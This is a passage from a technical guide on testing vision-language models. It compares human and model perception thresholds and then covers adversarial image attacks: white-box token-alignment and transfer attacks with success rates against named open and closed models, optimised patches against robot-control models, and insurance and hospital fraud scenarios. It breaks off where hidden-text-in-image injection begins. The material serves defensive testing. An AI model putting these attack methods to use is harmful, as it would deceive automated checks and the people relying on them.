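The same doubt applies to a pilot experiment in which Chen and colleagues asked 16 models whether two images differed noticeably in contrast. Most models almost never answered "yes", and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did so in at most 20 percent of trials at any strength of change. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "yes" in 89 percent of trials, which the researchers call extremely high sensitivity. Yet it also answered "yes" to 75 percent of the weakest changes, which were below people's threshold in the same pilot.

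The model may detect contrast changes that people miss, or it may answer "yes" to nearly everything. Pairs of identical images would show which is true, but the published procedure includes none, because its first comparison is always between the original and the copy at level 1. The brightness and saturation tests accidentally come closest to providing a control. Their scales both start at a multiplier of 1, so the first copies differ from the original only through rounding. A "yes" to one of those pairs is a false alarm, but the procedure treats it as a sign of very fine perception.

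Two invented models show how much this can matter. Alongside the sensitivity index d′, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same animal, calculates a criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})]$$

A negative c means that the model prefers to answer "yes", and a positive c that it prefers "no".

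| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to altered pairs | 89% | 60% |
| "Yes" to identical pairs | 85% | 5% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Criterion c | −1.1 | 0.7 |

Model A reports more of the changes, but it can barely tell altered pairs from identical ones. Someone who tested the models only on altered pairs would choose A for a document checker and get a system that flags almost every document. Model B misses 40 percent of the changes, but when it flags a document, that is useful evidence that the document was altered.

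The window of three levels only partly protects against guessing. If a model sees nothing and answers "yes" at random with probability p, it passes the window at any given level with probability p³, so its average threshold is level 1/p³. For p = 0.5 that is level 8, slightly better than people's result for brightness. For p = 0.85 it is level 1.6. This calculation assumes independent answers. The contradiction check would catch some of the guesses, but a fluent model can easily produce a false analysis to support its "yes".

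Strong preferences for one answer are common in real models. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested whether models could judge the danger of someone being struck on a construction site, using images in which the relevant objects were near each other or far apart. An InternVL model gave every far image a score on the dangerous side. Its score moved in the right direction when the objects were near, but its constant lean towards "danger" was almost eight times as large as that movement, so the visual evidence affected the score without changing the answer. In text-based tests of logical inference, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", so one correction won't work for all of them.

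Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results in the two experiments also seem inconsistent. If it really answered "yes" to three quarters of the weakest contrast changes in the pilot, its contrast threshold in the main experiment should have been very low. Instead, it was 36.39 out of 50, worse than the 7-billion-parameter version's, which rarely answered "yes" in the pilot. The two experiments used different photographs, and the contradiction check may have rejected many answers in the main one, but neither seems enough to explain the reversal.

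For some other models, the procedure probably measures whether they can write a valid answer. More than 80 percent of the responses from the DeepSeek-VL2 models and several small Qwen2-VL and LLaVA models were invalid, mostly because they lacked the required analysis. The procedure counts each invalid response as a failure to notice the change. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's thresholds, which are near or beyond the end of nearly every scale, may therefore have little to do with its vision.

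The people and the models did different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. People saw the images flicker in place, so any difference appeared as movement and they didn't have to remember one image while looking at the other. The models had to compare two separate images, after preprocessing that may have removed the detail that differed. Some of the gap between 2.24 and 7.76 for noise must come from this difference, but the study gives no way to work out how much. The entrance quiz also excluded people whose judgements differed too much from those of the experts, so the 12 participants may be more observant than ordinary office workers.

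### A better protocol

Most of these problems have known solutions, which a tester can combine in one experiment.

**People and models should do the same task.** Each trial shows two images side by side, and the observer answers "same" or "different". *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows that matching the tasks is practical. In that study, 1,667 adults and 19 models judged the same portraits after seeing the same kind of labelled examples. Some models favoured one answer more strongly than any person did, a difference that is visible only because the tasks matched. It also helps to run separate trials in which people see the images after the model's preprocessing has resized them. If people also miss the change in those trials, the resizing removed it, and the model's error is not a failure of perception.

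**Half of the pairs should be identical.** The identical pairs need the same re-encoding as the altered ones, or the model could use compression marks to tell the two kinds apart. If a model never answers "different" to an identical pair, its false-alarm rate is zero and d′ is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of trials before calculating the rate for every model.

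Chen and colleagues always started from the weakest change and stopped at the first run of "yes" answers, so a few lucky guesses could end the search early. A tester should instead show every observer every level of change in random order, and swap the two images half of the time in case the model treats the first image differently from the second.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a model's answer to a yes-or-no question reflects its judgement, its preference for the word it answers with, and its preference for the option printed first. The study used moral dilemmas, but varying the question works for images too. Half of the prompts can ask whether the pictures differ and half whether they are the same. A model that answers "yes" to both questions about the same pair shows a bias. The examples in the prompt also affect the answers. Changing the practice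 images in the portrait study changed about a quarter of the models' verdicts.

The tester fits a psychometric curve to the answers from all levels, with the false-alarm rate as one of its terms, then reads off the threshold and reports its uncertainty. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues came close to this design. They used 160 contrast levels, with 10 different noise images for each combination of level, frequency and prompt. Their curve leaves out false alarms, but the levels start at zero contrast, so it should be possible to calculate from their data how often each model reports a pattern in a blank image. The fitting method has to be the same for people and models. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* took human data from an earlier study that had defined its thresholds differently, and refitted the original answers before comparing them with its model's.

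A test can also avoid yes-or-no answers. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a multimodal model two side-by-side patches of noise that differ in contrast. The model chooses between them, so a general bias toward "yes" can't affect the result. A bias toward the left-hand patch is still possible, but it is easy to detect if the correct answer is on the left in half of the trials. The experiment also places extra trials near the level where the model becomes uncertain, because trials that are far too easy or far too hard provide little information about the threshold.

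Answers to a forced choice can still be biased. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) had 20 people and several image classifiers label pictures partway between an elephant and a rabbit as one or the other. The classifiers were more sensitive than people to small changes, but also more biased toward one animal. The study plots the curves for both groups with 95 percent intervals, so readers can judge whether a gap between people and machines is larger than the noise.

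With 100 pairs at each level, the standard error is about 5 percentage points when the detection rate is near 50 percent. Testing eight levels requires 800 altered pairs and 800 identical ones. Using five prompts for each pair means asking each model 8,000 questions, which is easy to automate. A person who spends five seconds on each of the 1,600 pairs needs more than two hours, so the tester will have to divide the pairs among many people, who should all view them under the same recorded conditions.

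### Are the usual attack budgets invisible?

Attack researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible because its budget ε is small. The LMM-JND study allows a rough check, because it measured people's threshold for noise at a PSNR of 41.2 dB. An attack that changes every colour value by the full budget has a PSNR of 48.1 dB at 1/255, 42.1 dB at 2/255 and 36.1 dB at 4/255. If the perturbation looks like noise, it should be invisible to people at 1/255, just too faint to see at 2/255 and visible at 4/255. Few attacks change every value by the maximum, and smaller changes give a higher PSNR. But if the changes are spread evenly between −4/255 and +4/255, the PSNR is about 40 dB, which is still slightly on the visible side.

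This check is reliable only if an adversarial perturbation looks like random noise, because PSNR ignores the pattern of an error. In the same laboratory, people did not notice JPEG damage until PSNR fell to 32.8 dB, or changes in saturation until it fell to 31.2 dB, so an error of either kind at 36 dB would be invisible. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also altered images by adding noise or by filtering out detail, with the same average pixel error in both cases, and found the noise easier to see because it was unrelated to the picture's content. Adversarial changes to grass or hair will be harder to see than changes spread over a clear sky.

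The flicker task also makes 41.2 dB a strict standard, since reviewers rarely have a clean copy to switch to. Studies that show people actual adversarial images are closer to what reviewers do, but their results conflict.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people detected small perturbations poorly and large ones much better. It concludes that perturbations of 8/255 may be "too easily noticed" to count as successful attacks, and that even untrained operators could usually identify the cause of a model's error at that budget. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) does not clearly support a higher limit. Its 36 participants compared original and attacked images side by side and rated the difference as imperceptible (1), perceptible but not annoying (2) or annoying (3). The average was below 2 for budgets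 up to 8 grey levels and above 2.5 for 16 and 32, but an average just below 2 could mean that nearly everyone saw the change and nobody found it annoying. The original was also always on the left, so participants knew which image was supposed to be worse.

The newer *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection. Participants labelled 50 images, half of them attacked, as perturbed or clean. They correctly identified 42 percent of the attacked images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4 percent at 8/255. These hit rates suggest that most attacks would get past a person who is actively looking for them, but interpreting them requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images labelled as perturbed. At 8/255, a false-alarm rate of 27 percent would mean that participants were guessing, while a rate of 2 percent would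 mean that they could see a real difference in many of the attacked images and chose "clean" when in doubt.

The same researchers ran a second test in which ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84 percent of the images from one method, AnyAttack, but only about 30 percent of those from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Since every image had been attacked and the participants had to choose exactly half, these percentages only rank the four methods and don't measure how many images looked clean. All four methods used the same budget of 16/255, so attacks with an identical ε can evidently look very different.

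*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about faces. Detection rose with ε but also depended on the attack. At ε = 20, people detected 54 percent of the images from an attack called Bandits, fewer than for two equally effective attacks. DSSIM, a measure of how much an image's structure has changed, followed the size of the attack so closely that it added no information about visibility. A more complex formula than PSNR is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for human viewers.

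*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) has the most careful design. Its perturbations targeted neurons in a part of the visual cortex that handles object recognition. Fifty online workers completed about 138,000 trials in a balanced experiment, and the researchers corrected the detection rates for each person's bias. People detected perturbations of ε = 1 with 51 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. That ε is not the same as a budget of 1/255, so the result cannot show that people miss changes within that budget, but the method is right for testing that claim.

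Visibility also depends on how reliably the attack must succeed. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work dependably against a network trained to resist it. Before relying on a paper's claim that an attack is imperceptible, a tester should therefore check that the claim holds at the attack strength the threat requires and on the kind of image the system receives.

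These results give some confidence that changes of 1/255, and probably 2/255, are invisible to an ordinary reviewer. Whether a reviewer notices a change of 4/255 depends on its pattern and on whether the reviewer has the original to compare. Published detection rates for changes of 8/255 and above vary so much that visibility has to be tested with the actual images and reviewers.

### Thresholds inside the model

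Asking a model questions is slow, and its answers have the biases described above. A tester with access to the weights might prefer to compare the vision encoder's outputs for the original and altered images. A small difference would then mean that the model cannot detect the change.

*Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, develops a threshold of this kind. Its method, FeatJND, estimates how far each internal feature can move before the model performs worse on its task. This is an effect threshold measured inside the network, so it requires no report from the model. FeatJND is meant to help engineers control feature quality when resources are limited. It describes changes that the model can tolerate, so it gives no guarantee against a change designed to do harm.

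The paper's motivation matters more to a tester than its method. The paper argues that the size of a change in the features is an unreliable guide to its consequences, since a large change may barely affect the prediction. Encoder measurements by Chen and colleagues also suggest that feature distance is unreliable. On average, encoders placed images with a level-10 contrast change slightly closer to the originals than images with the weaker level-5 change. Feature distance can help explain a blind spot that a tester has already found, but it cannot replace testing the model's answers.

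### What is known about 2026 models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models, and fitted thresholds for people and current frontier models on the same task are still missing. The closest substitute is *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark that tests 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of web-page screenshots.

Zhang and colleagues altered one style property of one element on each page, such as the thickness of a heading, the roundness of a button's corners or the spacing between letters. They used three sizes of change for each of 13 properties, with 100 pairs of pages for every combination, and added 500 identical pairs. The models had to list the differences in their own words, and a language model judged whether the list included the real one. Three people checked 477 of these judgements, and their majority verdict matched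 97.1 percent of them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 60.5 percent of the large changes, 38.9 percent of the medium ones and 22.7 percent of the small ones. Its 50 percent threshold, averaged over all properties, is therefore between the medium and large changes. GPT-5.4 identified 48.8 percent of the large changes and Claude Opus 4.7 identified 41.2 percent, so their thresholds are above the range tested. These models had to find and name the change without a hint, which is harder than confirming a change named in the question, so we can't tell from these figures whether perception has improved since GPT-4o.

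The identical pairs help separate perception from readiness to answer. Kimi K2.5, an open model, found 36.4 percent of the changes, close to Gemini's 40.7 percent, but it also reported differences in 12.8 percent of the identical pairs, against 1.6 percent for Gemini. The resulting d′ is about 0.8 for Kimi and 1.9 for Gemini. Both values are rough, because a hit required the right description while any difference reported in an identical pair counted as a false alarm, but Gemini's is clearly higher. InternVL3.5 raised no false alarms but found only 4.2 percent of the changes, because it rarely reported anything.

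Across the 13 properties, the size of a change in pixels had almost no correlation (−0.08) with whether models found it. Gemini found 87.0 percent of the changes that shifted whole rows of text, but no model found more than 26.7 percent of the changes to colour gradients, even though these altered more pixels than some of the easier changes. A browser agent's threshold for detecting moved text therefore doesn't predict its threshold for detecting a recoloured button, so testers have to measure the property that an attacker would change.

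*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compares models with people. Four of its tasks, with five items each, require the observer to spot differences between contours, fields, signals or strokes. Six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, succeeded in 4 of 120 attempts in total, while three people averaged 19 out of 20. The gap is too large for chance to explain, even with so few items. But the items are not graded by the size of the difference, and only exact answers counted, so a model could have seen most of a difference and still scored zero. The result therefore shows that people are far better at the whole task, but not how small a change people or models can detect.

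## Testing for hidden image changes that alter what a model sees

In the JPEG test by Chen and colleagues, compression just below a model's average reported threshold still changed some models' answers, with no attacker involved. An attacker can search for the pattern of pixel changes that changes the answer most, and that pattern may have hundreds of times the effect of random noise of the same size.

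### Why an unreported change can still steer the answer

A very simple model shows where a factor of hundreds comes from. Suppose an insurer's software decides whether a photographed car is damaged by computing one score from the image's d colour values. It multiplies each value x<sub>i</sub> by a weight w<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results, and a positive score means "damaged":

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

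Assume that all the weights have the same size, w, but that half are positive and half negative. An attacker who knows the weights and has a budget of ε raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Each of the d changes then adds εw to the score:

$$\Delta s_{\text{aligned}} = d\,\varepsilon w$$

Random noise of the same size raises or lowers each value by ε with equal probability. Most of these changes cancel out, and the average effect is zero. Their variances add up, though, and each is (εw)², so the typical effect (one standard deviation) is:

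$$\Delta s_{\text{random}} = \sqrt{d\,(\varepsilon w)^2} = \sqrt{d}\;\varepsilon w$$

The aligned change therefore moves the score √d times as far as a random one. A 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. An attacker who changes 388 values by one grey level, each in the right direction, moves the score as far as random one-level changes to all 150,528 values typically do.

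Brightening the photograph doesn't change the score at all in this example, because it adds the same amount to every value and the positive and negative weights cancel exactly. The software would tolerate a very large change in brightness and still react to a tiny aligned change.

The same arithmetic explains how a change can alter a model's answer without the model reporting the change. Whether two images look different depends on a second score, the difference score, which has its own weights. If those weights are unrelated to the damage score's weights, a change aligned with the damage score moves the difference score no more than a change with random signs would. The aligned change then moves the damage score 388 times as far as the difference score, so the effect threshold can be far below the reported threshold.

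The two scores in a real model may well be related. If an attack makes a model mistake a dog for a cat, the model would probably report a difference when shown the original photograph next to the altered one. That wouldn't help the insurer, whose software receives only one photograph and has no original to compare it with.

Real weights are unequal, which lowers the linear model's factor to Σ|w<sub>i</sub>| / √(Σw<sub>i</sub>²). If only one patch of 14 × 14 pixels affects the answer, only 588 values matter and the factor is at most about 24.

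Real models also aren't linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. One full-sized step in the direction that looked best from the starting image, which would be the ideal attack on a linear model, made it mislabel 49.2 percent of images. Ten smaller steps, with the direction recalculated each time, raised that to 99.6 percent.

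Finally, the formula describes a single score, but an attacker who wants an LMM to see a cat instead of a dog has to change hundreds of visual tokens at once. The factor of 388 makes it plausible that very small changes to an image matter, but it takes an experiment to find the smallest change that makes a particular LMM fail.

### Making a model see a different picture

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) report the most direct experiment so far in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. Researchers had rarely tested this kind of attack with budgets below 4/255, and existing methods had limited success at or below that level, so models seemed robust to such small changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models seemed robust because the attacks were weak.

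Their method, TokRA (token-level representation alignment), starts with a source image, which the model will receive, and a target image, which the attacker wants the model to see. In Qwen3-VL, each visual token comes from a fixed square of the picture, whatever the picture shows. Once the two images have the same dimensions, every token in one has a counterpart in the other. TokRA adjusts the source's pixels within the budget so that each token becomes as similar as possible to its counterpart:

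$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(t)\big)$$

Here x is the source, δ is the perturbation, t is the target and f<sub>i</sub> is the token at position i of N. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Qwen3-VL passes four sets of visual tokens to its language model, one at the input and three added in early layers, and TokRA matches all four. The language model receives no other visual information, so if the match were perfect, it could not distinguish the altered source from the target.

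Zhang and colleagues took 469 pairs of photographs, covering 102 kinds of subject, from the public COCO collection. Some pairs were close in meaning and others far apart. For each altered image, they asked Qwen3-VL in four separate conversations to name the main object, describe the image in a sentence, say whether the target was present, and say whether the source was present.

An attack met the strict criterion only if the model named the target, answered that it was present, and answered that the source was absent. The one-sentence description didn't count because it could mention one object and omit the other. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers. The table also shows results for the older Qwen2.5-VL.

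| Budget | Qwen3-VL: strict success | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: strict success | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

The effect threshold, defined here as the budget at which half of the attacks work, depends on the attacker's goal. It is between 4/255 and 8/255 on both models for complete replacement, but between 2/255 and 4/255 for getting the model to confirm an absent object. An ordinary reviewer probably wouldn't notice a change of 2/255 and might not notice 4/255.

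The confirmation figures need a baseline because a photograph whose main subject is a car may also contain a dog, and some models answer "yes" too readily. The nearest thing to a baseline is the result for PA-Attack, an older method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for comparison. At 1/255 it barely affected Qwen3-VL, which denied the source in only 0.4 percent of images but still confirmed the target in 8.1 percent. TokRA's 35.0 percent at 2/255 is well above that, but not all of it is due to the attack.

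PA-Attack also shows that removing the source and inserting the target are separate problems. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images in which the model denied that the source was present rose from 7.5 to 30.9 percent. The model named the target in under 1 percent of images across that range, and no attack met the strict criterion.

A third method had the opposite weakness. It adjusts the image until the model gives a chosen answer to one question, in this case what the main object is. It did better than TokRA on that question at 4/255, but the model often still reported that the source was present. Its strict success stayed at around 24 percent from 4/255 to 16/255, while TokRA's rose to 72 percent. A tester who asked only the question used to compute the attack would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

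An attacker could exceed even TokRA's 38.2 percent at 4/255. When Zhang and colleagues matched only the three sets of tokens added in early layers, strict success rose to 50.1 percent. Matching only the set at the input gave 12.6 percent. They present these figures as a side experiment, but the higher one is the better estimate of the risk for a defender.

### Video

Smaller changes were enough for video. Zhang and colleagues tested 128 pairs of five-second clips and reached 35.9 percent strict success with changes limited to 1/255, a single grey level. The model confirmed the target in 70.3 percent of the clips. The same limit produced almost no complete replacements on photographs.

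It isn't clear why video is easier. The clips came from a different collection and covered 36 kinds of subject instead of 102, which may explain part of the difference. More frames also give the attacker more values to change, which would help if the linear explanation holds, but they give the model more tokens that the attacker has to move. In a test at 2/255, strict success was 57.8 percent with 4 frames and 60.9 percent with 20. Two of the sampling rates in that test selected the same four frames, and their results still differed by 2.3 percentage points, so the 3.1-point gap between 4 and 20 frames means little.

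The video result also depends on the attacker knowing which frames the software will sample. TokRA alters only those frames, so a different sampling rate would pick up unaltered ones.

### When the model mixes both pictures

The strict criterion counts partial successes as failures. At 4/255, Qwen3-VL reported that the target was present in another 42.4 percent of photographs, but either did not name it as the main object or also reported that the source was present. Zhang and colleagues call this partial replacement. Under TokRA, many of these cases became complete replacements with larger budgets.

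Whether partial replacement causes harm depends on the threat. A driver claiming for a nonexistent dent only needs the model to report one, even if it also mentions the undamaged door. Someone uploading a prohibited photograph needs the model to report no prohibited content, so making it also report a kitten doesn't help. Testers should count an attack as successful if it produces the answer that would cause harm. For the driver, the relevant figure at 4/255 would be closer to 80.6 percent than to 38.2 percent.

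In many altered images, the model blended source and target into one believable scene, an effect Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. Given an image of a dog altered to look like a cat, Qwen3-VL described the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit stone steps. Given a film scene altered to resemble a video of someone peeling potatoes, it described the peeling but kept the woman, outdoor setting and watermark from the film. When asked for the main object, it answered "banana", which was in neither video.

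Such a description gives readers little sign that it is wrong. An adjuster who compares it with the claim will find the right car park and the right colour of car, and may trust the rest. Fusion also occurs in attacks that meet the strict criterion, as in the example of the cat on the steps, so a plausible background is not evidence that the model identified the main object correctly.

### How far the white-box results reach

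TokRA is a white-box attack, so it needs the weights of the model it targets. Zhang and colleagues did not test the altered images on other models. They also saved each image without compression and at a size that preprocessing leaves unchanged, so the perturbation reached the model intact. They did this to measure the difficulty of replacing the picture separately from the added difficulty of making the change survive an upload. The results are most relevant to an organisation that runs an open model and passes images directly to it.

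The evidence covers two models from one family, and on LLaVA-1.5 the method didn't converge within the allowed steps. That could mean LLaVA is more robust or just that the attack was poorly tuned for it. Nobody checked the AI judge's decisions against human ones. The judge is more likely to have made mistakes on the naming question than on yes-or-no answers, because it had to accept synonyms but reject broader or narrower terms. If a model called a target cat a "kitten", for example, the judge might have counted the attack as a failure.

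Other white-box work shows that results depend heavily on the method. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four small open models through the vision encoder alone, which holds 1.6 to 18 percent of each model's parameters. They paired 1,000 images at random and counted a targeted attack as successful if a judge model rated the attacked model's one-sentence description as fitting the target image. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, the attacks succeeded 9.2 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 41.2 percent on Granite-Vision, 26.4 percent on FastVLM and 2.0 percent on Phi-3.5-Vision.

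TokRA achieved 66.1 percent on a larger Qwen2.5-VL model at only 8/255 and under a stricter criterion. The two experiments used different images, so their results are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the 9.2 percent reflects the attack's limits more than the model's resistance. An effect threshold found by attacking a model is only an upper limit, because a better method may succeed with a smaller change.

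The attacker's goal matters as much. Zini and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, which only have to make the description wrong, and counted an attack as successful if the new description differed in meaning from the original. These attacks succeeded at least 93 percent of the time on every model, including Phi, which had resisted almost all the targeted attacks. Some of those successes may be ordinary variation, since a model can describe a busy photograph differently after any small disturbance. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have shown how many. Still, a model isn't robust if an attacker can reliably make its descriptions wrong, even if the attacker can't control what they say.

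### Attacks on models with secret weights

Most companies use closed models, whose weights neither they nor an outside attacker can examine. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around this by computing the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are public, and sending the altered image to the closed model. This can work because vision encoders trained on similar images and captions tend to represent pictures in similar ways. If a change makes a dog look like a cat to several public encoders, it has a fair chance of exploiting something they share with the closed model.

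An attack can fit the surrogate model's quirks so closely that it fails on other models. In the classifier tests by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6 percent of images, but it fooled VGG-16, a similar classifier, on 36.5 percent and a vision transformer, which has a different design, on 7.5 percent. The cruder one-step attack was half as effective on ResNet-50 but did better on the other two, at 54.6 and 11.9 percent. Newer methods partly avoid this problem by averaging over many variations of the image, and one reached 84.6 percent on VGG-16 and 46.3 percent on the transformer.

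An attacker who can't inspect the closed model needs a larger perturbation budget, because the change has to fool several surrogate models at once and still work after unknown preprocessing. Transfer attacks on LMMs usually use budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, and people can often see changes of 16/255.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, one of two influential methods from that year. M-Attack matches crops of the source image to the target instead of only comparing whole images. It is also one of the four attacks whose visibility people ranked in the test described earlier. The paper's subtitle claims over 90 percent success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. According to Zhang and colleagues, evaluations of this kind score how closely the model's description resembles the target's, or how many keywords the two share.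 A description that mentions both the dog and the cat can score well but would fail the strict criterion.

Jia, Gao and colleagues added local detail in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025). Their method groups similar patches within each image and finds the best pairing of groups across the two images. Unlike TokRA, it can pair a patch in one corner with a patch in the opposite corner. PRAFAttack (2026) extends this idea by also matching features from inside the encoders.

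Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (*Beyond Random Starts*, 2026) tested PRAFAttack on three current closed models at 16/255. They computed the perturbations on five public encoders and improved them with SPARK, a network trained to supply a good starting perturbation. Each model described the altered image in at most 20 words, and a judge model rated how similar that description was to the same model's description of the target image. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1, which roughly means "same subject", counted as success. Each row of the table covers 1,000 image pairs.

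| Test images | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, kinds of object used to train SPARK | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet, other kinds of object | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| ObjectNet, a separate collection | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% |

SPARK accounts for only a small part of this. Without it, the rates in the first row were 31.9, 69.1 and 45.5 percent. Chance matches between descriptions can't explain much either, because AnyAttack, a much weaker method, scored 0.4 percent on six open models under the same criterion.

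So current closed models are vulnerable to changes computed without access to them, at least when the changes are large enough that careful reviewers may notice them. The table doesn't rank the three companies on security, because all three models faced perturbations from the same five encoders, and a different set might suit GPT better and Claude worse. The rates also fell on ObjectNet for every model, so a tester can't assume they hold for invoices or X-rays.

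A smaller perturbation budget weakens the attack. With three surrogate encoders and without SPARK, PRAFAttack's average success rate on the six open models fell from 61.6 percent at 16/255 to 22.5 percent at 8/255.

Measured attack success also depends on the judge. When Shahgir and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-6.1 Terra, score the same descriptions from the six open models, PRAFAttack's average success with five encoders rose from 72.6 to 82.4 percent. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the budget is the same, and the success rate of over 90 percent claimed in 2025 doesn't show that the newer models are safer.

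A 2026 contest on driving models gives another reason not to use white-box results to predict whether attacks will transfer to other models. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams first attacked a known model that answers questions about road scenes. The next phase used new scenes, and half of the score came from a model that the organisers kept hidden. The team that led the first phase finished fifth, and the team that had been eighteenth finished second after adopting a method designed for transfer. The contest also allowed visible text in the images and extra words in the questions, so its scores don't measure how often hidden changes succeed.

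### Robot-control models

Robot-control models, often called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Attacks on them usually place a visible patch in view of the camera, as Xu and colleagues did, but they also work by moving the encoder's output in a chosen direction.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a test on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, an open model. The researchers ran each of two tasks 50 times with an 18 × 18 cm printed patch in the workspace and 50 times without it. With the patch, the success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on the other.

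Success here means completing a task, and a robot may fail simply because a strange object is in the way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured this effect with OpenVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The robot failed 23.5 percent of the time with no patch and 39.5 percent with an ordinary one. With an optimised patch, it failed every time when the attacker had the model's weights and 86.0 percent of the time when the attacker didn't. More than a third of the failures in the latter case would therefore be expected with an ordinary patch, though the optimised pattern clearly adds to them.

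The same researchers also tried to cause a particular movement, not just a failure. When they put the printed patch in view of a real robot arm that was moving a slice of bread to a basket, the arm went to the position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Removing and replacing the patch is an easy way to check that it, and not some other fault, caused the behaviour.

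### A procedure for testing

Source and target pairs should come from the threat model. For the insurer, the source could be an undamaged car and the target a similar car with a dent. For a hospital, the source could be a scan with a tumour and the target a scan without one. Pairs of unrelated objects are convenient for comparing models, but they don't show whether an attacker can make the small change in meaning that would benefit them. Using more pairs also makes the result more precise. For a result near 40 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 pairs and about 4 with 469.

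For each pair, the tester computes a separate attack at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and plots success against the budget. Each budget needs its own attack because a strong perturbation shrunk to fit a smaller budget succeeds less often than one made for that budget. When Shahgir and colleagues scaled down or clipped perturbations that SPARK had made for 16/255, at most 5.3 percent worked at 8/255, compared with 22.1 percent when they trained SPARK for 8/255.

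The tester should ask the model several questions about each image, each in a new conversation: what the main object is, whether the target is present, whether the source is present, and whatever the deployed system would ask. Some of the questions must be ones the attacker's method did not use. If the system acts on the answer, for instance by releasing a payment, the tester should record that action too. People should also grade a sample of the answers so that the tester can report how often the AI judge was wrong.

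Every question needs controls, which the tester runs on the same pairs:

| Image shown to the model | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Unaltered source | How often the model reports the target when nobody has attacked |
| Source with random noise at the same ε | Whether any disturbance of that size changes the answer |
| Unaltered target | Whether the model can recognise the target at all |
| Attacked source | The effect of the attack, compared with the other three |

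The noise control should randomly raise or lower each colour value by the full budget, as in the √d calculation. Suppose the insurer's model reports a dent in 40 percent of attacked photographs, but also in 35 percent of noisy ones. The main problem would then be that the model finds dents in poor photographs, and an honest driver could trigger that by accident.

Testers should report white-box and transfer results in separate tables because the two tests involve different attackers. The white-box test is for open models and models developed by the tester's own company, and it shows what someone with the weights could do. The transfer test is for closed models, and its report should list the surrogate encoders, the budget and the number of attempts per image. Testers should run the transfer test once with lossless files and once through the product's normal upload route to see whether compression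 and resizing (covered under the defence tests) change the results.

A low transfer rate with one attack is weak evidence of safety. On the same images and six open models, AnyAttack succeeded 0.4 percent of the time and PRAFAttack 61.6 percent. A tester who tried only AnyAttack would have thought all six models were secure.

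## Testing for instructions that people do not see in an image

An attacker who puts a written instruction in an image only has to keep people from noticing it, and does not have to compute a perturbation. The attacker can write text that becomes legible only when software shrinks the image, or make the text so faint or small that a busy reader misses it.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

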